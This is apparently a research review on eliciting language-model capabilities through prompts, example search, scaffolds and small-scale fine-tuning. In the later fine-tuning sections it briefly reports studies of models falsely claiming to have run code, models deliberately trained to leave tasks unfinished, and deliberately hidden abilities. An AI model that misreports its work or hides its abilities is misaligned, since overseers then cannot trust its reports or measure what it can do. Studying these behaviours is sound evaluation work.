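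The paper mainly studies excess description length, a measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning that is useful on new questions. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records −log₂ *p*, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer when the model gives it probability *p*. After training, the evaluator adds up these numbers and subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new answers using the final model's predictions.

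For instance, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2 to the correct answers for three training examples, each measured just before it trains on that example. Encoding these answers takes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 bits. If encoding each new answer with the final model takes 0.5 bits, the excess description length is 5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 bits. Under this measure, a yes/no example adds at most about one bit, however many rules it eliminates.

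Training on random labels should give an excess description length of zero on average, because the labels contain nothing that helps to predict new ones. This calculation assumes that the model already spreads its predictions evenly over the allowed labels. A base model may not, which could explain why randomly labelled examples help in a prompt. When Shrivastava and colleagues looked at prompts that ended with a stray space, Llama's likely next words were mostly numbers. Even a random "True" or "False" is informative to a model in that state. Donoway and colleagues treat format as a separate component that a model learns quickly and early, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself to measure capability.

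Excess description length is defined for a training procedure that changes the model. A demonstration does not change the weights, so applying the measure to prompts is only an analogy. The idea that still applies is that a model needs little information to use an ability it already has and much more to acquire a new one.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, supports that idea with experiments on several families of models and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single training example were often enough for it to reach much of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. In another experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation. The models then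 needed 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, which suggests that prior knowledge causes the difference.

These experiments measured what models learned in training. They make it plausible that one example in a prompt can also bring out much of an ability, but they do not show how often a search over prompts would find such an example or how close it would bring the model to its maximum performance.

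### Examples that get in the way

Examples can interfere with an ability the model already shows. Rostami gave Qwen2-VL-2B photographs to sort into four categories. It was right 94% of the time with no examples and 38% of the time with 64 correctly labelled ones. A smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The answers were still valid labels, so a format check would not have caught the errors. The collapse appeared only after the first few examples, so a single example may do much less harm. Its severity varied sharply between models, but size did not determine which were vulnerable, and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also lost accuracy.

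For models trained to reason at length, a worked example affects the reasoning as well as the answer. Long and colleagues found that older models copied the style of their demonstrations in tasks such as summarising, even without being told to. When a model solves a mathematics problem, this imitation can change which steps it takes. That can help a model that would otherwise answer too quickly, but it may hurt one that already has a good method.

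Recent evidence suggests that reasoning models gain little from examples and often do worse with them. Wang, Liang and colleagues measured losses with one example and larger losses with more, reaching 35% on AIME 2025 with three. The models copied steps and also failed to transfer the method. In one question, the task was to find ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbours, which rules out three in a row. In the example, a problem about forbidden pairs was solved by listing every pair. The model did not make a list for the chairs, and wrongly ruled out any two adjacent ones.

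Two of the five models had been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which also generated the examples. Some theorists think a demonstration acts like a small amount of further training. If so, more solutions of the same kind should have done these models little harm, but their accuracy fell too.

Elsewhere the effect is weak but not always negative. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) replaced the standard worked examples for mathematics tests with solutions by stronger models. The new examples generally did better, and six of them raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. Overall, though, they gave strong models little or no improvement over zero-shot prompting. In Thieffry and Martinc's reading-level tests, one example of each level raised the rank correlation by only 0.016 when models used their built-in reasoning, compared with 0.080 when they answered directly,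 though the two figures come from partly different sets of models. The gain is probably smaller with reasoning because a model that reasons first can work out much of what an example would have shown.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested at which stage a harmful example lowers a model's accuracy. They let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then removed the example and asked for an answer based on that reasoning. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but still below zero-shot accuracy. The example therefore did some of its harm during the reasoning and some when the model wrote its final answer. An evaluator can use the same procedure on a helpful example to check whether the gain remains when only the reasoning is kept.

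They also found a way to benefit from the examples. The model first compares the example with the new question, then writes down which methods should carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the example's worked solution. With an added step to check and revise its work, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 12 points on AIME 2025 over answering directly. GPT-4.1, which is not a specialised reasoning model, went from 34% to 48% without the added step. The procedure uses more computation than a single answer, but it beat other methods that spend extra computation on each question. An example can thus lower a model's score when it is just placed before the question, yet still contain information the model can use. An exhaustive search with a fixed template would rank such an example below the empty prompt.

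## Prompts that the corpus does not contain

A search over 1,000 demonstrations can cover the whole corpus and still try almost none of the prompts the model could receive. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^*L* possible prompts of *L* tokens. If *V* is 100,000, a worked example of 100 tokens is one of 10^500 possible strings. Testing every one-token prompt on 200 questions, at 1,000 calls a second, would take 5.6 hours. Testing every two-token prompt would take 63 years, and every three-token prompt about 6 million years.

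Most of those strings are nonsense, but leaving them out doesn't make the search feasible. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 sensible prompts of 100 tokens. The evaluator needs to know whether any of the untried prompts would do much better than the best one found.

### A search over every short prompt

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) made a complete search possible by limiting the vocabulary to two tokens, 0 and 1, which leaves only 65,534 prompts of 1 to 15 tokens.

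The experiment used small neural networks trained to predict sequences of coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a hidden bias, so the network had to infer the bias from the flips it had seen. The experiment also included an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows how common each bias is in training and draws the best possible inference from the flips. A task is a coin with a particular bias. The best prompt is the string of flips after which the predictor gives the highest average log-probability to sequences from that coin.

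In one setting, half of the training coins landed on 1 with 20% probability and the other half with 70% probability. The task was to predict the 70% coin. The best prompt was all 1s, even though a natural sample from that coin would have about seven 1s in every ten flips. A 1 is 3.5 times as likely to come from the 70% coin as from the 20% coin, while a 0 is less than half as likely, so every 0 in the prompt is evidence for the wrong coin. The table shows the ideal predictor's response to three prompts of five flips.

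| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance that the next flip is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five 1s | 99.8% | 69.9% |
| Four 1s and one 0 | 98.3% | 69.1% |
| Three 1s and two 0s | 85.8% | 62.9% |

Five 1s was the best prompt for a coin that lands on 1 only 70% of the time, which is hard to explain without knowing which coins were in the training data. When every bias was equally common in training, the best prompts looked more like samples from the task. For example, when prompts were limited to ten flips, the best one for predicting ten flips of the 70% coin had seven 1s and three 0s. Wenliang and colleagues doubt that real text is so evenly distributed, because languages are biased in many ways.

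For a 60% coin, which never appeared in training, the share of 1s in the best prompt had no clear relation to 60%, and the prompt's length changed unpredictably. As the length limit rose, the best prompt sometimes stayed short and then suddenly became longer. An evaluator who finds that short examples work best may therefore not have tried enough long ones.

### Expert demonstrations and the best prompt

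Another experiment tested whether expert demonstrations are the best way to bring out expert behaviour. The task was a game with two slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The training data came from simulated players whose skill ranged from choosing at random to Thompson sampling, a near-optimal strategy that usually picks the machine that seems better but still tries the other when it is unclear which is better. Each training sequence contained a player's eight choices on one pair of machines, followed by 300 on a new pair. A predictor trained on these sequences can infer the player's skill from the first eight choices and play the new game at that level.

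Wenliang and colleagues tried all 65,536 possible prompts, each a record of eight choices and their outcomes, and measured the reward over the next 300 choices. In the four best prompts, the player tries one machine, wins nothing, switches to the other and stays there, winning every time except perhaps the last. The player explores very little, but the record is strong evidence of skill, because a player who chose at random would probably have gone back to the first machine.

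Expert demonstrations earned less on average than these prompts, and less than a handwritten prompt that showed almost pure exploitation of one machine. They had to be about four times as long to earn as much as the best prompt. One likely reason is that many games reveal little about skill. If both machines pay out equally often, an expert's choices can look much like a random player's.

However, this compares the best prompt with an average expert demonstration. Under the rules of the game, about 3% of the expert's eight-choice records would exactly match one of the four best prompts, so a corpus of 1,000 records would contain about 30 matches. The result is a good reason not to pick an expert demonstration at random, but searching a large corpus of expert demonstrations would probably work well here.

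A corpus is more likely to lack the best prompt when examples are long. The 70% coin produces five 1s in a row 17% of the time, but 30 in a row only about once in 44,000 attempts. Missing that prompt would make little difference, because a typical sample of 30 flips already leads the ideal predictor to assign almost all its probability to the right coin. It is unclear whether the same is true of natural language.

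### Why a complete search can pick the wrong prompt

Luck in the test questions can make even a complete search pick the wrong prompt, and adding questions does not always help. In the earlier example of the 20% and 70% coins, suppose prompts have up to five flips, and the search scores each prompt by how well the ideal predictor, given that prompt, predicts a set of single flips from the 70% coin. The prompt of five 1s will score highest only if at least 69.8% of the flips in the set are 1s. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the predictor expect slightly fewer 1s will fit the set better.

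The formula Wenliang and colleagues derive for this case gives a 65% chance of finding the best prompt with 10 test flips, 55% with 100, 57% with 1,000 and 68% with 10,000. More data can lower the chance because the most common result with 10 flips is exactly seven 1s, just enough for the best prompt to win. Results this close to the threshold are rarer in larger sets, and the chance is nearer to one half until the set is very large.

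In this setting, many prompts are almost equally good, so chance variation in the data determines which one scores highest. With prompts of up to ten flips, the search could not reliably find the best prompt for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, even with many long test sequences. In the slot machine game, it found one of the four best prompts only about 80% of the time with 100,000 simulated games per prompt.

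Picking the wrong prompt often makes little difference to the score. On the ideal predictor, prompts chosen using only 1,000 shorter games scored nearly as well as the best ones. An evaluator can therefore get a good estimate of the ceiling without finding the best prompt. Explaining why the best prompt works is harder, because repeating the search with new questions may produce a quite different one.

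### How far the coin results apply to language models

Wenliang and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, wrote many positive and negative prompts of up to about 20 words, and the researchers measured how much each prompt helped the small models predict the text of other reviews.

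The best prompts averaged about three words. "Already forgetting about it." was among the best for GPT-2 on both negative and positive reviews. Searching 250 reviews very rarely found one of the best prompts, and a 50% chance of finding one required about 1,700 reviews. Studies of prompt optimisation commonly use about 200 examples.

The search covered only a list of candidates, so the "best" prompts were only the best on that list. The prompts were also short remarks about films rather than worked examples, and the models predicted reviews instead of answering questions. The theory does not cover instruction tuning either. A user can ask an instruction-tuned model for a sequence with 70% ones, but the coin experiments included no equivalent of such a request. The work shows that natural-looking examples can be worse than strange ones, but not how often this happens in current models or how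 much it lowers accuracy.

### Adding examples to a fixed prompt

One way to look beyond single examples is to keep the best one and search for another to add to it. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They started from URIAL, a fixed prompt that uses a set of rules and three sample conversations to make a base model behave like an assistant.

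The researchers drew 100 examples at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality instructions and responses, and tried each as the fourth example in the prompt. They tested the prompts on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses a language model to grade the answers from 1 to 10. They kept the example with the highest score on the opening questions, then searched for a fifth and a sixth in the same way. To save money, they dropped candidates that scored below a threshold. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers during the search, and GPT-4 graded the answers from the final prompts shown here.

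| Prompt or model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL with its three examples | 6.95 | 7.00 |
| One example added | 7.61 | 7.52 |
| Two examples added | 7.77 | 7.47 |
| Three examples added | 7.81 | 7.43 |
| Instruction-tuned version of the model | 8.27 | 8.06 |

For both models, the first added example closed about half of the gap to the instruction-tuned version. The next two helped Llama a little but didn't help Mistral. Adding randomly chosen examples also stopped helping after roughly 10 to 30.

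The search used the same questions as the final test, so the gains may be somewhat too large. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test with 805 instructions, the first added example raised Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7.28% to 8.61% but lowered Mistral's from 8.22% to 7.53%. Zhao and colleagues expect that a search over more than 100 candidates would find better prompts.

Even a larger search over single exchanges could not have found prompts whose examples include a follow-up question and answer. All of URIAL's examples are single exchanges, and with them Llama scored only 5.31 on follow-up questions, compared with 7.73 for the instruction-tuned version. The score rose to 6.44 when the researchers extended the same three examples with a follow-up question and answer, and to 6.71 when they instead kept the original prompt and added three other two-part examples in a separately labelled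 group.

### Why the best pair may leave out the best example

Adding one example at a time can fail because examples interact. Suppose a shop wants a model to answer 50 questions about refunds and 50 about deliveries. Example A explains refunds well, B explains deliveries well, and C covers both less clearly. Assume a pair does as well on each topic as the better of its two examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Refunds | Deliveries | Total |
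|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| A and C | 45 | 32 | 77 |
| B and C | 32 | 45 | 77 |
| A and B | 45 | 45 | 90 |

A search that builds on the best single example will choose C first and can then reach only 77. The best pair scores 90 and doesn't contain C. If the evaluator also dropped every example that scored below 60 on its own, it would remove both members of the best pair before the second round.

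For some tasks, no single example contains enough information. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo pairs of numbers that followed a hidden rule such as *y* = −4*x* + 6. Infinitely many straight lines fit one pair, so it takes two different pairs to determine the rule. The best single-example score could therefore be very low no matter how many pairs the corpus contained, even if the model could apply the rule perfectly after seeing two. Another of their tasks switched the labels of news categories, so that "World" stories were labeled "Sports" and "Sports" stories were labeled "Business". A single example can show only one of these changes.

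EASE searches for an ordered set of five examples. With 100 candidates, there are about 9 billion such sets, and EASE tests only 165. It uses a language model to turn each ordered set into a list of numbers, then trains a small neural network to predict the set's score from that list. It next tests a set whose predicted score is high or uncertain. To limit computation, EASE first discards sets whose examples have little in common with the validation questions.

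Wu and colleagues then used EASE to choose an instruction together with the examples. Accuracy rose on 13 of the 17 tasks that still had room for improvement and fell on three. On a task about picking out a letter in a word, it rose from 53.3% to 100%. On a task about finding a linear rule, with 10% of the examples wrong, it fell from 73.3% to 45.0%, though results varied widely between runs of that search. These scores, too, were measured on the questions used for the search.

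Adding instructions to the search cannot lower the true maximum if "no instruction" remains an option. A drop of 28 points means either that every prompt had to include an instruction or that the search missed a better prompt. A partial search of a larger space can thus give a lower estimate of the ceiling than a search of a smaller one.

The choice of examples mattered less when the model had more training on the task. As Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Vicuna, on three tasks, EASE's advantage over testing random sets shrank from 3–10% to almost nothing. This suggests prompts missing from a corpus are a bigger concern for unfamiliar tasks.

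### Using good examples to write new ones

An evaluator can also use the winning examples to create better ones. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, developed a method called BRIDGE for tasks where the corpus contains questions and correct answers but no reasoning:

1. The model answers the questions in the corpus, and the method keeps the correct answers with the reasoning that led to them.
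2. A search tests 32 different sets of these examples and picks one that scores well, with some preference for small sets.
3. The model answers the corpus questions again with the chosen set in its prompt. Its new correct answers and reasoning replace the old examples.
4. The method repeats the search and the rewriting.

The idea came from an analysis of long prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Wan and colleagues scored random sets of examples to estimate how much each example contributed. When identifying geometric shapes, the model did at least as well with the ten most useful examples as with the 30 least useful. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it did almost as well with fewer than 20 chosen examples as with all 42.

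BRIDGE was tested on 16 reasoning tasks with 75 labelled questions each. Even ignoring order, 75 questions can form about 4 × 10^22 sets of examples, so the search tried only a tiny fraction of them. The scores are averages over separate test questions.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the initial correct solutions | 79.6% |
| Best set from the first search | 82.1% |
| Solutions rewritten with that set | 84.6% |
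| Best set from the second search | 85.8% |
| Solutions rewritten with that set | 87.1% |

Rewriting the solutions twice without first choosing a set reached only 82.4%, so selecting good examples contributed to the improvement. A third search lowered the average slightly, to 86.3%.

The gains varied greatly. On a task of tracking objects as they change hands, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 95.8% after the first search alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the whole procedure added less than one point.

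The questions and answers in the corpus stayed the same, and the model wrote all the new reasoning. A low ceiling may therefore reflect poor solutions in the corpus rather than the model's limit. An evaluator could apply the same idea to single examples by having the model rewrite the solutions in the corpus with the winning demonstration in its prompt, then searching the new version.

### Long jobs with tools

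A single example is least likely to be enough when the model has to work for hours with tools. A full record of one programming job can contain hundreds of commands and their results, most of them specific to that job. Exhaustive search also takes much longer. If each attempt takes half an hour, testing 1,000 demonstrations on each of 200 tasks requires 100,000 hours of work by the model.

The result also depends on the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, organises its steps and decides when to stop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measured this effect by running five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search and file readers. Every combination got the same questions and three attempts at each. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and using tools, one made a plan and then carried it out, and one divided the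 work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

Changing only the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 percentage points on a subset of the harder questions. Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from structured scaffolds at the harder level, although the researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. At that level, the three-part scaffold beat the simple alternating one for Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Testing one model with another's best scaffold may therefore underestimate what it can do.

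Scaffolds can also affect which tasks a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software problems, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. At least one scaffold solved each of 184 problems, but all five solved only 52. The 184 is like a per-question best score, so some of its lead over 147 may come from having five attempts at each problem.

The differences come partly from how the model works under each scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the results of scientific papers. Under the Claude Code scaffold, the model took 41% of its answers from the text output of the original code and 3% from looking at a figure. Under another scaffold, CORE-Agent, the shares were 21% and 31%. A demonstration written for one of these scaffolds might show a method that works poorly under the other.

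Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 66.7% of customer service tasks with one scaffold and 40.0% with another. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about two tasks.

The choice of scaffold matters much more on some tests than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. Estimated agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research, although the 95% intervals were wide. The paper recommends using several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the models themselves.

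The time limit can also lower the score. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on improving small language models by training them. Performance generally rose with more time, though Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. If an evaluator searched 1,000 demonstrations with a one-hour limit on such a task, the best score might depend more on the limit than on the demonstrations.

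## What changing the weights adds

Fine-tuning often raises a model's score above the best the evaluator found by prompting. In the earlier invented case, it did so by 14 points. Experiments that limit what the training can change, or how much data it uses, give some evidence of how much of the difference comes from eliciting abilities the model already had and how much comes from teaching it new ones.

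### The share of the gap recovered

Let *Z* be the zero-shot score, *M* the best-single-example score and *F* the score after fine-tuning, all on the same questions. The share of the gap that the best prompt recovers is

(*M* − *Z*) / (*F* − *Z*).

In the invented case, this share is (66 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 65%. A typical example, at 52%, recovers 30%. If the winning example scores only 62% on held-out questions, and the 40% and 80% scores stay the same, the share falls to 55%. The held-out figure is better because selection bias inflates *M*.

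The share depends on the training as well as the prompt. If more training data raised *F* to 90%, the share would fall from 65% to 52%, even with the same prompt and original model. The share is also unstable when training adds little. With *Z* at 78% and *F* at 80%, a one-point error in *M* changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share exceeds 100% whenever the prompt does better than the training.

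### When a gain counts as elicitation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and as creation, or teaching, if it adds new ones to the set.

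Under this definition, a very large gain can still be elicitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

*e*^(*R*/β),

where *R* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

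Suppose the model writes a correct solution 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. The multiplier for correct solutions is *e*^5, or about 148, and accuracy rises from 1% to 60%. The model could already write all of those solutions before training. If it had started with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct solution, the same training would raise that to only about one in 7 million.

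Li and Liu argue that the name of a training method does not determine whether it teaches a model or only elicits abilities the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers, can teach if the answers contain solutions the model would never have written. Reinforcement learning may only elicit, as in the calculation above.

A weakness of the definition is that what counts as reachable depends on the budget. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt will probably turn up in 256 attempts but probably not in ten. Li and Liu accept this and offer no single way to estimate reachability, so two evaluators could classify the same gain differently.

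### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to separate the two is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, across several kinds of task and model families.

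At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two short sentences. That is too little to store many facts or a long procedure, but it may be enough to change how the model uses its billions of frozen weights, for instance by making it answer a question instead of continuing the text. This fits the finding in *Bits That Count* that teaching a new ability takes far more information than eliciting one the model already has.

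The recovered gap has other possible explanations. Much of it could come from correcting the form of the answers. The model may also have seen similar questions in its original training, in which case the small change to the weights helps it recall them. Or the change may combine skills the model already has into a procedure it has never carried out, and whether that counts as elicitation is debatable.

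*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Each one shifts many of the model's weights at once, in directions fixed beforehand. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

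Morris and colleagues suggest that the training signal explains the difference. A written solution contains many details without marking which ones matter, so the model has to learn them all. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Over many attempts, the features that lead to right answers stand out, and the effects of the rest cancel out.

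The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the ability. An evaluator who tried only supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters would have found a gain of 7 points instead of 15, and might have concluded that the model had less of the ability.

Some of the 15 points probably depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In a second comparison, which takes its baseline from another study, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. The evidence from harder problems is better. Across six mathematics tests including GSM8K, the untrained model averaged 40.3% and full fine-tuning 55.2%. Training 13 parameters raised the average to 50.1%, closing 66% of the gap, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%, closing 87%. Qwen models also needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every size.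 Morris and colleagues say this may be because Qwen's original training included similar problems.

#### A control for the parameter count

Finding that a task needs few trained parameters is more informative when a comparable task needs more. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for behaviours. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

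Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only part of an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. With 5% of the adapter trained, false claims about code reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The test separates the behaviours only when an intermediate number of parameters is trained, because the model learned nothing with too few and learned all three behaviours with the whole adapter.

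The result supports the idea behind the few-parameter experiments, but it concerns a tendency rather than an ability. Qwen can surely write an angry message and differs only in how readily it does so. Slow learning is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The researchers had deliberately trained one model to leave tasks unfinished in certain situations, yet it struggled to learn that behaviour generally when they trained only 5% of its parameters.

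### Reinforcement learning with one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, limited the data instead of the parameters. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and chose their examples as follows:

1. Train the model on 1,209 problems for 500 steps.
2. Record how often it solves each problem in each pass through the data.
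3. Rank the problems by how much that success rate varied over time.
4. Go back to the original model and train it on a single problem from the list.

Training on one such problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209. That problem ranked thirteenth, and training on the top-ranked one gave 72.8%. These scores come from the saved version of each model that did best on average across six tests, so they contain a little selection bias.

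The choice of problem mattered less than the elaborate ranking suggests. Of the fourteen problems the researchers tried individually, twelve raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong answer in the key, which raised the score by 18 points, and one the model almost never solved, which raised it by 9.

The top-ranked problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although the correct value rounds to 12.7. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in another 6.3%, so it could hardly have learned the method from this problem. Correcting the key made little difference to the result.

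Most of the gain came from correcting the format of the model's answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded any response from which a program could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Trained this way on all 1,209 problems, the model scored 65.0%. They therefore attributed 8.6 of the 37.6 points of improvement to something beyond format correction. Trained on the top-ranked problem alone, the model scored 65.4% with the format reward and 72.8% with the original reward, a difference of 7.4 points.

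"Format" here includes finishing a response with an answer, as well as putting that answer in the right place. A second model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the original model's responses and found it in 35.8% of them, close to the program's 36.0%. But about 40% of the responses ended in heavy repetition, which could keep the model from giving an answer. Rewarding an extractable answer probably made the model finish more often.

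The problem's content accounted for some of the rest. Training on just the last step of the sail problem, the cube root of 2048, reached only 65.4%, the same as training with the format reward.

### The same example as a prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues also put the sail problem in the prompt as a demonstration, with a solution the model had written. They compared it with the worked examples that Qwen's developers supply for this test. The table gives MATH500 scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and the share of the gap recovered. *F* is the score after training on the sail problem.

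| Method | 1.5B score | 1.5B share | 7B score | 7B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.0% | 0% | 51.0% | 0% |
| First of Qwen's examples in the prompt | 34.6% | −4% | 54.0% | 11% |
| All four of Qwen's examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 38% | 59.2% | 29% |
| Sail problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 63% | 75.4% | 87% |
| Training on the sail problem | 72.8% | 100% | 79.2% | 100% |

For the larger model, prompting with one demonstration did nearly as well as training on the same problem, averaging 37.4% across the six tests compared with 40.2% for training. Prompting did better on three of the tests, including OlympiadBench, where it scored 41.3% compared with 39.1%.

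For the smaller model, training scored 13.8 points higher than prompting. Rewarding format alone on the same problem gave 65.4%, 6.4 points above the prompt, so nearly half of training's advantage could come from fixing format errors that remained with the demonstration. This split is approximate because the demonstration may have improved the reasoning while leaving some responses unfinished.

These shares probably underestimate what the best single example could recover. The researchers tried only the sail problem and Qwen's examples as prompts, not the other 1,208 problems, and they had ranked the sail problem by its behaviour in training. Trying all 1,209 on MATH500 would take about 600,000 model calls, while training on the sail problem took about 1.6 million attempts to reach the reported score.

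Those attempts are the main difference between the two uses of the example. A demonstration gives the model one finished solution to read. In training, the model gets only the problem and writes 1,024 solutions at every step, in groups of eight, while a program checks the final answers. Each solution then receives the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

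If two of the eight solutions are right, each of those scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. So one problem gives many comparisons between the model's own ways of working, including some that no written solution would show.

The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average on the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. The training rewarded variety, so the model kept trying new approaches and occasionally failed, which kept the comparisons informative. By step 1,860 its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish and would probably be useless as demonstrations, but its work on MATH500 remained readable and 74% accurate.

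### Where one training example fails

If all eight solutions are wrong, they all receive the same score and the model learns nothing. Training on one example therefore works only if the model can already solve it sometimes. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the result depends on the match between model and task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one mathematics problem or one logic puzzle, chosen by the same ranking method, and compared the results with those from training on a full dataset.

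SynLogic contains 35 types of artificial puzzles. Operation and Counterfactual are two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test meant to depend little on prior knowledge. The last column gives the share of the full dataset's gain that one example recovered.

| Model and test | Zero-shot | One example | Full dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 81% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% | 76% |
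| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 38.4% | 79.6% | 34% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | −2% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% | −36% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 56% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one example works only when the model and task are already well matched, which they measure by pass@*k*. On that view, the training activates strengths the model already has, while an unfamiliar task needs a full dataset.

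Memorized test problems could explain part of Qwen's result on MATH500. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could do this for any Operation question, and one example still helped both models on those questions.

A stranger result on Operation also points to elicitation. When the researchers trained Qwen on the logic dataset and rewarded incorrect answers, its Operation score rose from 27.2% to 60.8%. Qwen is very unlikely to have learned correct methods from those rewards. Rewarding only the format raised the score to just 37.2%, so better formatting alone doesn't explain the rise.

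The failure on SynLogic is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Neither model solved the chosen puzzle in its first attempts, so it should have given them almost nothing to learn from. This also makes it unclear why training on that puzzle helped with Operation. The researchers then tried two puzzles that Qwen had solved in 5 of 16 and 1 of 16 first attempts. Its accuracy rose on those puzzles and on others of the same type, but not on other types. If the 35 types are equally common, mastering one completely would add less than 3 points to the overall score.

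### Absent or out of reach

Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical zero-shot scores. The same can happen with every example in a corpus, so a low best-single-example score does not show whether the ability is latent or absent. With the 7B mathematics model, the first of Qwen's own examples recovered 11% of the gap and the sail problem recovered 87%. Searching only examples like the first would have greatly underestimated the model. Sometimes no prompt may be enough, as in *The Elicitation Game*, where only fine-tuning brought out one deliberately hidden coding ability.

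An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can investigate whether it has an ability that the search failed to elicit. Suppose a model scores 2% zero-shot, 4% with the best example and 43% after training on thousands of problems. The best example recovers only 5% of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. If training 100 parameters raises the score to 40%, and the new answers are correct as well as properly formatted, the model probably already had the ability and no example in the corpus elicited it. The evidence is stronger if training the same 100 parameters helps little on a control task with newly invented rules.

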